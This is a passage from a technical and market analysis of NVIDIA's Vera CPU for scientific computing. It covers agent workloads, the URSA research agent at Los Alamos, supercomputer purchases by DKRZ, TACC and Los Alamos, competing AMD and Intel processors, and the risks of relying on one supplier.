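| ChemCrow, medium molecules | 53% | At most 47% | At most 1.29 |
| Claude Code, five sets of tasks | 71–98% | 2–29% | 1.01–1.16 |
| Coding agents in *AgentCgroup* | 40–45% | 13–24% | 1.07–1.13 |

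The coding agents in the last row spent most of their remaining time starting up, including preparing the isolated environments they work in. Startup took 31–48% of the total time, more than running the tools did.

Agents that run heavy scientific calculations have the most to gain from a faster CPU, but an agent that runs simulations may still gain little. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), an agent adjusted the settings of simulation models and spent most of its time waiting for the language model. A full run took roughly four to seven times as long as one with BAxUS, a conventional optimization method. For a problem like that, switching to the conventional method would probably save more time than buying a faster CPU.

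### Small tools and faster cores

The gains in the table are also optimistic for ordinary tools, because some tool time isn't computation. Yuan and colleagues found the highest tool share on tasks with many web searches and downloads, and a faster CPU can't make a website respond sooner.

In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's responses on 39 command-line tasks and replayed them so that the CPU did the same work every time. They then subtracted the model's time to isolate the CPU's. Raising the clock speed of a desktop Intel chip from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz, a factor of 2.2, made the typical task only 1.15 times as fast, or 1.34 times as fast with eight agents running at once. Giving a single agent four cores instead of one helped by at most 5%.

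These results suggest that a faster core speeds up the small scripts an agent runs between simulations by less than its benchmark scores imply. They don't apply to a large simulation, because it can keep all 88 of Vera's cores busy.

NVIDIA's headline figure for agents, up to 1.8 times the speed of x86, is also a per-core figure. The white paper that GamesBeat reprinted includes NVIDIA's estimated scores for whole servers on the integer part of SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of processor tests. Two Vera processors scored 925 and two 128-core AMD processors scored 898. By these estimates, Vera is about 1.5 times as fast per core, but the whole server does only 3% more work. The faster cores would shorten an agent's wait for a single script, but a center running hundreds of scripts at once would get about the same amount of work from either server.

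DeepInfra, which runs AI models for customers, found a bigger advantage. StorageNewsletter's *Benchmark Study from DeepInfra Confirms Nvidia Vera CPU Outperforms Leading CPUs* reports that Vera was up to 2.2 times as fast as competing chips on DeepInfra's own agent workload. DeepInfra got early access to Vera through NVIDIA, and a maximum speedup gives little idea of the average.

### URSA at Los Alamos

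Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has ordered Vera for three supercomputers, developed its own open-source research software, URSA (the Universal Research and Scientific Agent). In URSA, several specialized agents propose hypotheses, plan experiments, run simulations and analyze the results. According to the laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026), the agents work in nested loops of planning and checking, and change their approach as results come in.

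One early use of URSA was in inertial confinement fusion, which compresses a tiny capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. Finding a good design traditionally takes thousands of computationally demanding simulations. URSA chooses which designs to simulate, and the laboratory says this greatly reduces the number of runs, though it gives no figure. An agent that chooses well therefore needs less CPU time to find a good design. The laboratory also says it still has to make URSA more reliable, since agents can misinterpret data or miscommunicate with other software.

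NVIDIA says Los Alamos showed that, on URSA workloads, Vera delivered seven times the performance of the CPUs in Crossroads, the laboratory's x86 supercomputer. Crossroads uses 56-core Intel Xeon Max chips, which Intel launched in January 2023, more than three years before NVIDIA launched Vera. A center choosing a machine for 2027 would compare Vera with much newer x86 chips.

NVIDIA doesn't specify whether the sevenfold gain is per processor, per core or per node, but its wording suggests per processor. In that case, each Vera core was about 4.5 times as fast as a Xeon core in Crossroads, because Vera has 88 cores and the Xeon has 56. If the gain is per core, the Vera processor was 11 times as fast as the Xeon.

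URSA's gain is well above the other Los Alamos results on either reading. NVIDIA reports a gain of just over three times on Branson, the laboratory's heat-transfer simulation. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) gives a design target of more than three times Crossroads' performance per CPU. Memory bandwidth is unlikely to explain the difference, because the Xeon Max has fast memory built into its package. URSA may rely more on Python and other irregular code, which suits the Olympus core, but this is a guess without a description of the test.

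NVIDIA credits the measurement to Los Alamos, but it is unclear where the test ran. NVIDIA's post was circulating by late June, and in mid-July the laboratory dated the arrival of its first Vera server to that summer, so the researchers may have used early hardware elsewhere.

The sevenfold figure probably leaves out most of the time spent waiting for the language model. If the model took more than a seventh of the original cycle and ran no faster, no CPU could make the whole cycle seven times as fast. In the wing example, a CPU seven times as fast would cut the 80-second cycle to about 29 seconds, a speedup of 2.8 times. If the CPU and model times were swapped, the speedup would be only 1.27 times.

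### Faster models and more agents

Faster language models make better CPUs more valuable, because simulations then take up a larger share of each cycle. Switching from Qwen to GPT-5.6-luna cut the physics agent's total time by two-thirds but raised the share spent on simulations from 38% to 70%. Raj and colleagues saw a similar shift with a coding agent. Running code took 25–38% of its time on a machine with a slower GPU and up to 65% on one with a faster GPU, although the two machines also had different CPUs.

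Models can also be cheap enough to run constantly. The physics agent made an average of 163 calls to GPT-5.6-luna per study, costing between $0.23 and $1.05 per study. At that price, a laboratory could afford hundreds of agents, and the number of simulations it can run at once might become the main limit.

If each agent spends 20 seconds in the model and 60 seconds waiting for a simulation that fills one Vera processor, a rack of 192 processors can support 256 agents. At any moment, 192 of them are waiting for simulations and 64 are using the model. None of these simulations needs more than one node, so NVIDIA's Ethernet rack would work just as well.

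Agents waiting for a simulation still take up GPU memory, because the server keeps the processed record of their work ready for the next step. On two H100 GPUs, Yuan and colleagues could run 15 agents at once and reuse about 99% of this stored data. With 20 agents, the data no longer fit in memory, reuse fell to 17%, and the model generated text for each agent at little more than half the previous speed. Faster simulations ease this problem because if the cycle falls from 80 to 52 seconds, a laboratory can complete the same number of experiments per hour with about a third fewer agents.

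### Models that replace simulations

The case for more CPUs depends on agents continuing to run conventional simulations. An agent could instead use a surrogate, a neural network trained on earlier simulations to predict the result of a new one. Surrogates usually run on GPUs and can produce a result in a small fraction of the time a simulation takes. In a similar approach, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

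Many of the other tools agents use also run faster on GPUs. In *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026), 11 of 19 tools ran more than five times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU. Three had no GPU version, and one ran faster on the CPU because moving data took 97.5% of its GPU time. The 19 tools included many neural networks for images, speech and text, so the proportions may differ for a research agent's tools.

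NVIDIA supports both approaches. On the day it announced the rack, it introduced Nemotron for Science, a collection built around an open language model that research centers can run on their own machines. Argonne National Laboratory and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre are adding the model to their research agents. A center could run it on GPUs and have it launch simulations on a Vera rack. The collection also has nearly 50,000 chemistry questions for training and testing models that predict how molecules behave, including how well they dissolve. A reliable prediction could replace a simulation or a laboratory experiment.

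In the wing example, suppose a surrogate takes one second per shape, and the agent uses it for nine of every ten shapes and simulates the tenth as a check. The average cycle falls from 80 seconds to about 27, and CPU time per shape falls from 60 seconds to an average of 6. A CPU that is 1.9 times as fast would then make the agent only 1.12 times as fast.

But the surrogate first needs training data. If that takes 10,000 simulations of 60 seconds each, one processor would need about a week, and a rack of 192 would need less than an hour. Since the surrogate saves 54 seconds of CPU time per shape, it reduces total CPU use only after about 11,000 shapes. It may also be unreliable for shapes very different from those in its training data, so a new kind of wing could require another round of simulations. A group that tests a few hundred designs before moving on to a different problem would do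 better to keep simulating, while a company that screens millions of similar designs would have good reason to move most of the work to GPUs.

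## Who is buying Vera and which processors compete with it

Two US centers have ordered about 13,000 Vera processors for nodes without GPUs, and DKRZ, the German climate computing center, is also buying some. All three are getting the chips in supercomputers from Dell, HPE or Bull. No buyer of NVIDIA's own 192-processor rack seems to be public yet, which isn't surprising for a product due in early 2027.

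### The climate computer in Hamburg

DKRZ runs simulations for climate researchers across Germany. Its current supercomputer, Levante, consists mostly of CPU nodes. DKRZ (2021) put it at about 2,900 nodes with AMD's Milan processors and a peak of more than 16 petaFLOPS (16 million billion FLOPs per second). Only 60 nodes, or 2%, were due to get GPUs. DKRZ gave their combined peak as 2.8 petaFLOPS, about a sixth of the total. It warned that such mixed hardware makes scientific software harder to develop, and promised to help its users.

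DKRZ had experience with NVIDIA's CPUs and Arm software before it chose Vera. In 2025, it added more GPUs to its Levante supercomputer using NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an Arm-based Grace CPU to a Hopper GPU. TOP500's *Levante GPU extension* lists a peak of 8.3 petaFLOPS for the new part.

DKRZ called for bids on Levante's successor, HLRE-5, in July 2025. The notice, *Beschaffung eines Hochleistungsrechners (HLRE-5)* (2025), specifies both CPUs and GPUs, at least 60 petabytes of storage and, if possible, a higher peak performance than Levante's 17 petaFLOPS. Price counts for 30% of the score and quality for 70%. DKRZ measures performance with a set of typical climate programs, so a bidder gains little from GPUs that raise peak performance but go unused during climate runs.

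This way of scoring suits Vera, which has as much peak memory bandwidth as six Milan processors at 205 GB/s each. Levante has about 5,800 Milans, two per node, so about 970 Veras, or five of NVIDIA's racks, would match its total bandwidth. Matching its peak arithmetic performance at the same clock speed would take about 2,800 Veras. The new machine could therefore run memory-bound climate models faster than Levante with far fewer processors.

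In October 2026, the press release *BULL liefert neues HPC-System für die Klimaforschung am DKRZ* (2026) announced that DKRZ had chosen Bull, the French supercomputer maker that built Levante. Bull won the Levante contract in a competition that drew four bids (DKRZ, 2020).

The table compares the two machines. The HLRE-5 details come from ServerNews' *В Германии появится суперкомпьютер на базе NVIDIA GB200 Grace Blackwell* (2026), which cites the announcement as published by the trade publication HPCwire. Levante's price comes from the German science news service idw.

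| | Levante | HLRE-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price, five-year contract | €32.5 million | €40 million |
| CPU nodes | AMD Milan | NVIDIA Vera |
| GPU nodes | NVIDIA A100, later GH200 | NVIDIA GB200 |
| Network | NVIDIA InfiniBand, 200 gigabits per second | NVIDIA InfiniBand, 400 gigabits per second |
| Main storage | 130 petabytes | 60 petabytes |

HLRE-5 costs 23% more than Levante did, not adjusted for inflation, and has less than half the storage. The price includes five years of maintenance. The Helmholtz Association, the Max Planck Society and the city of Hamburg are paying for it. Under DKRZ's tender, the first installation is planned for 2027, users will get access by early 2028 at the latest, and an expansion will follow later that year.

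ServerNews does not give the number of processors in HLRE-5, but reports that the system is meant to be able to run two global climate simulations at once, each with a grid spacing of 5 km. Such a grid divides the Earth's surface into about 20 million columns. Doubling the resolution takes about eight times as much computation, so going from 100 km to 5 km takes about 8,000 times as much.

### Chips in Bull's cabinets

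DKRZ's HLRE-5 has a CPU part that uses Vera and a GPU part that uses the GB200, which combines Grace CPUs with Blackwell GPUs. ServerNews says the GPU part will provide most of the computing power for AI. Its headline description of HLRE-5 as a Grace Blackwell machine and NVIDIA's statement that DKRZ selected Vera are both correct.

HLRE-5 will contain two generations of NVIDIA's CPUs, Grace and Vera. That should cause few problems, since programs compiled for Grace normally run on Vera. A group could prepare its data on one part of the machine and run its simulation on the other without maintaining an x86 version of its code.

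The Vera processors in HLRE-5 will almost certainly not come in NVIDIA's rack. HLRE-5 is a BullSequana XH3500, Bull's own liquid-cooled system, which can combine CPUs, GPUs and network parts from different manufacturers. It uses Quantum-2 InfiniBand, the generation before the Quantum-X800 in NVIDIA's rack. Bull also isn't one of the four companies that NVIDIA lists as sellers of the rack. NVIDIA's announcement mentions DKRZ right next to the new rack, so readers could easily assume that DKRZ bought one.

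The order is still good evidence that Vera can compete for climate work. DKRZ knows its programs, used them to test the bids and replaced AMD's CPUs. But it scored whole systems, including GPUs, storage, energy use and price, so Vera may not have been the deciding factor. The order also doesn't mean other climate centers should buy the rack, because they may be able to get the same chips in a system that suits their buildings better.

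### Horizon and the Los Alamos machines

The biggest known installation of Vera without GPUs is the CPU part of Horizon, TACC's new supercomputer in Texas, with 9,504 processors.

For two of the three HPE machines that Los Alamos has ordered, Mission and Veritas, NVIDIA gives the number of standalone processors.

| Machine | Standalone Vera processors | Cores | Equivalent in 192-processor racks | Opening |
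|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, TACC | 9,504 | 836,352 | 49.5 | Early users since November 2026 |
| Mission, Los Alamos | 2,300 | 202,400 | 12 | 2027 |
| Veritas, Los Alamos | About 1,150 | About 101,200 | 6 | Alongside Mission |

Mission will replace Crossroads, the laboratory's x86 supercomputer for classified nuclear weapons work. Mission's standalone Vera processors go into HPE Cray GX240 blades, which hold 16 each. The system needs 144 blades, which fit in four HPE cabinets.

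Veritas serves the laboratory's own research program and will be used to test technology for larger systems there. NVIDIA presents Veritas mainly as a machine for AI agents. The third machine, Vision, is for unclassified science. NVIDIA says Vision will have Vera CPUs but doesn't say how many standalone processors it will have.

Los Alamos seems to want much less memory per processor than the NVIDIA rack provides. NVIDIA says Vera gives the laboratory more than four times the memory per core of an x86 chip and six times the memory per node. If the comparison is with Crossroads, which has 128 GB per node, and each new node has two Veras, then each Vera has around 400 GB, while the rack provides about four times as much per processor. With memory this expensive, a buyer with similar programs might prefer HPE's blades or ask whether the rack comes with smaller modules.

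Mission and Horizon belong to organizations with large staffs of specialists. TACC tested Vera before installing it, and Los Alamos worked with NVIDIA on the design. A university that buys a single rack will have to rely much more on the rack's manufacturer, but it will benefit from the bigger centers' work, because they have to get hundreds of scientific programs running on Vera first.

### Machines where Vera mainly serves GPUs

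Many more supercomputers will contain Vera because their buyers chose NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, and Vera comes with them. In these machines, Vera runs the operating system, prepares data and handles the parts of a program that haven't moved to the GPU.

NVIDIA (2026) lists two large machines of this kind. HPE is building Blue Lion at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. It should come online in 2027 with about 30 times the computing power of the center's current system. Doudna, a Dell system, will serve users of the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California.

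These GPU orders are weak evidence of demand for the CPU rack, because a center could buy thousands of Veras with its GPUs and still run its old Fortran programs on AMD processors. But once a center has compiled its libraries for Vera and trained its staff for its GPU system, it can more easily add a CPU partition with the same chip.

### What NVIDIA gains from selling CPUs alone

Selling CPUs on their own gives NVIDIA a share of budgets that used to go to AMD and Intel. NVIDIA supplied Levante's network and the GPUs in a small part of the machine, while AMD supplied the CPUs in every node of the original system. In HLRE-5, NVIDIA supplies all the processors and the network. Mission replaces an Intel machine, and Horizon succeeds Frontera, which also runs mainly on Intel chips.

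Entering this market costs NVIDIA fairly little extra because it needed Vera for its GPU systems anyway, and every chip sold on its own helps pay for the design. A CPU order can also bring in a network order, as it did at all three centers. NVIDIA uses Vera itself to design new chips, according to La Rocco in *Chipdesign und Engineering*.

Cloud companies are a much larger market than supercomputing centers. Roach calls Oracle's standalone Vera service a win for NVIDIA because a major cloud company is now using the chip outside the NVL72. Scientists can also use the service to test Vera cheaply. They can rent a machine for a few days, compile their program and compare its running time with that on their present cluster. This tests the speed of one node but doesn't predict the speed of a rack with InfiniBand.

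NVIDIA's customers can still combine its GPUs with other companies' CPUs. Oracle's planned expansion also includes clusters that attach Rubin GPUs to servers with two Intel Xeon 6 processors. NVIDIA has an interest in that option too, since it agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel and to use custom Intel x86 processors in some of its own AI systems.

Supermicro sells the 256-processor version of the rack mainly as an addition to the NVL72 GPU system. Hartware's *Supermicro präsentiert flüssigkeitsgekühltes NVIDIA Vera CPU-Rack mit 256 CPUs für Agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement that customers can install the rack by itself or next to the NVL72. NVIDIA can easily reach AI companies that already have NVL72 racks and need CPUs for their agents.

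NVIDIA's filings have traditionally divided data center revenue into computing and networking, with CPUs and GPUs both counted as computing. By a rough calculation, the scientific orders add little to NVIDIA's revenue. If each of the 12,954 standalone Veras at TACC and Los Alamos sold for $20,000 with its memory (a guess, since NVIDIA publishes no prices), the total would be about $260 million. NVIDIA's revenue passed $50 billion per quarter in 2025, so these orders, spread over more than a year, would equal about half a percent of one quarter's revenue.

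Scientists therefore have little influence over what NVIDIA builds next. If AI agents need fast cores and scientists need wider vectors, NVIDIA has a strong financial reason to build for the agents. The two groups have mostly the same memory bandwidth needs, but NVIDIA would rather sell GPUs for arithmetic.

### Relying on one supplier

A center that buys the rack gets its processors, network and recommended compilers from one company. If it also has NVIDIA GPUs, nearly all of its computing depends on NVIDIA's prices, delivery times and plans. This is already common. *Europe deploys a record 35 new Nvidia AI supercomputers* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 35 machines based on NVIDIA's technology are in development in Europe, for more than 3 million researchers.

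The risk is greatest when a center needs to expand or repair a machine it already has. For example, DKRZ plans to enlarge HLRE-5 in 2028. If it wants more of the same nodes, only NVIDIA can supply the chips, and DKRZ will have less bargaining power than when several companies were bidding. The modular design of Bull's system gives DKRZ some protection, since the new nodes could in principle use another processor.

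Switching away from Vera takes less software work than switching away from NVIDIA's GPUs. A program written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs, needs translation before it runs on an AMD GPU, but a Fortran program tuned for Vera is still Fortran and can be compiled for other CPUs. Moore and colleagues at Bristol compiled everything with the free compiler GCC, so a center doesn't have to use NVIDIA's compilers. Moving back to x86 takes about as much work as moving to Arm did, and most well-known programs already run on both.

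Scientists would hardly need to change their code to move from InfiniBand to another network, because their programs use the network through MPI, which also runs on Slingshot and Ethernet. But a center can't easily connect another company's switches to an InfiniBand machine, so it would normally have to wait for its next supercomputer to change networks.

NVIDIA argues for buying everything together because the parts work better that way. Ian Buck, NVIDIA's vice president for high-performance computing, says in the company's announcement that simulations need processors that keep large data sets moving and stay fast as programs grow. He argues that Vera meets those needs by combining custom cores, fast memory and InfiniBand with compilers and libraries optimized for the chip. NVIDIA can also cite its open rack design and the four manufacturers that sell the system.

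The argument about performance is reasonable, but the Bristol measurements support only part of it. Vera's cores and memory work well together, but there are no published tests of a simulation across many Vera nodes, so it hasn't yet been shown that Vera and InfiniBand do too. InfiniBand also works with AMD and Intel processors. The four sellers can compete on service, installation and their own margin, but they all have to buy the same processors and switches from NVIDIA, which limits a buyer's choice.

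A center can protect itself by asking for bids based on performance, as DKRZ did, without specifying a chip. It can also agree on prices for spare parts and expansions before it signs. Keeping its main programs working on x86 makes a threat to switch suppliers more believable, and takes little work, especially if the center tests each new release on both kinds of processor.

European governments have their own reasons to worry about who supplies their supercomputers. *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the French government has renationalized Bull and that LUMI-AI is the company's first major deal since. Buying from Bull keeps the design and maintenance of a supercomputer in Europe, although the processors for HLRE-5 still come from the United States.

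### Venice and Diamond Rapids

The outside tests compared Vera with AMD's Turin and Intel's Granite Rapids. Someone ordering a rack in 2027 also has to consider their successors, AMD's Venice and Intel's Diamond Rapids. AMD has published the main figures for Venice.

Diamond Rapids is harder to judge. Intel originally planned it for 2026 and said in late 2025 that it had dropped a version with eight memory channels to concentrate on the one with 16. The table uses unofficial figures from early press reports: up to 192 cores and the same memory speed as Venice.

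| | NVIDIA Vera | AMD Venice, largest model | Intel Diamond Rapids, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 88 | 256 | Up to 192 |
| Vector width, bits | 128 | 512 | 512 |
| Peak memory bandwidth, GB/s | 1,229 | 1,638 | 1,638 |
| Peak bandwidth per core, GB/s | 14.0 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| Date | On sale since fall 2026 | Planned for late 2026 | Originally planned for 2026 |

Vera can do less arithmetic than Turin but has much more memory bandwidth. The largest Venice should exceed Vera in both. If its cores can do as much per cycle as Turin's, it has a peak of 8,192 FLOPs per cycle, 3.9 times Vera's. The roofline model would then give it a higher limit than Vera for both memory-bound and compute-bound programs. Its advantage will be smaller in real programs, because few use 256 cores perfectly and Vera's single compute die keeps delays between cores short.

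Vera still leads in bandwidth per core. That matters for commercial programs licensed per core and for programs that can't divide their work among hundreds of cores. But a 96-core Venice with all 16 memory channels, if AMD sells one, would have 17 GB/s per core, more than Vera.

Vera's advantage in energy efficiency should also shrink. By the earlier estimate, Vera has a peak bandwidth of 2.46 GB/s per watt, including its memory, which is 2.4 times as much as a 128-core Turin. If Venice draws 500 watts, as the largest Turin does, and each of its 16 MRDIMM memory modules draws as much as NVIDIA estimates for current ones, the total would be about 767 watts. Venice would then have a peak bandwidth of 2.14 GB/s per watt, and Vera's lead would fall to about 15%. With ordinary DDR5-8000 memory, Venice would use less power but lose more than a third of its bandwidth, and Vera would be about 1.5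 times as efficient.

NVIDIA could therefore keep an advantage for memory-bound programs in buildings with limited power, though a much smaller one than the 2.4-fold advantage it claims for OpenFOAM. The price of memory could matter more, because Venice needs the fastest MRDIMMs to overtake Vera, and those may be scarce and expensive in Venice's first year. A center should ask for quotes with both kinds of memory.

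Intel has confirmed that Diamond Rapids lacks Hyper-Threading, which it plans to bring back in the next generation, Coral Rapids. Bristol's results suggest that most simulations wouldn't lose much, since running a second thread per core sped up Intel's chip by an average of only 5% on the programs it helped. A program that mostly waits for memory, like Neutral, could lose more. For GROMACS and CASTEP, which already run much faster on Granite Rapids than on Vera, Diamond Rapids looks like a natural choice if it arrives soon enough.

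### Why Stuttgart chose AMD

The High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS) has chosen Venice for Herder, its next supercomputer. HLRS expects delivery in the second half of 2027 and plans to open the machine by the end of that year. HPE is building it with AMD's MI430X GPUs and the Slingshot network, so neither the processors nor the network comes from NVIDIA. HLRS expects Herder to have more than seven times the peak performance of its current machine, Hunter.

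HLRS and DKRZ were choosing CPUs for different jobs. HLRS's system description lists Venice as the "CPU host" for Herder's GPUs. Each MI430X GPU has 19.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, as much as 16 Veras, so a simulation that runs on the GPUs depends very little on CPU bandwidth. HLRS may have chosen Venice mainly because it goes with AMD's GPUs. Hunter already uses AMD processors, which makes the move to Herder easier for users.

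HLRS will still use NVIDIA hardware. EuroHPC JU (2026), the European Union's supercomputing partnership, has ordered the Stuttgart center an AI machine called HammerHAI, with NVIDIA's Grace CPUs, Blackwell GPUs and Quantum-X800 network. The center will then have a large system with each supplier's chips, both built by HPE.

Herder uses the same HPE Cray GX5000 platform as Mission and Vision at Los Alamos. A laboratory that already has the platform's cabinets, cooling and management software could choose AMD or NVIDIA for its next blades. It would have more freedom than a buyer of NVIDIA's rack, which holds only Vera, and could wait for tests of Venice before deciding.
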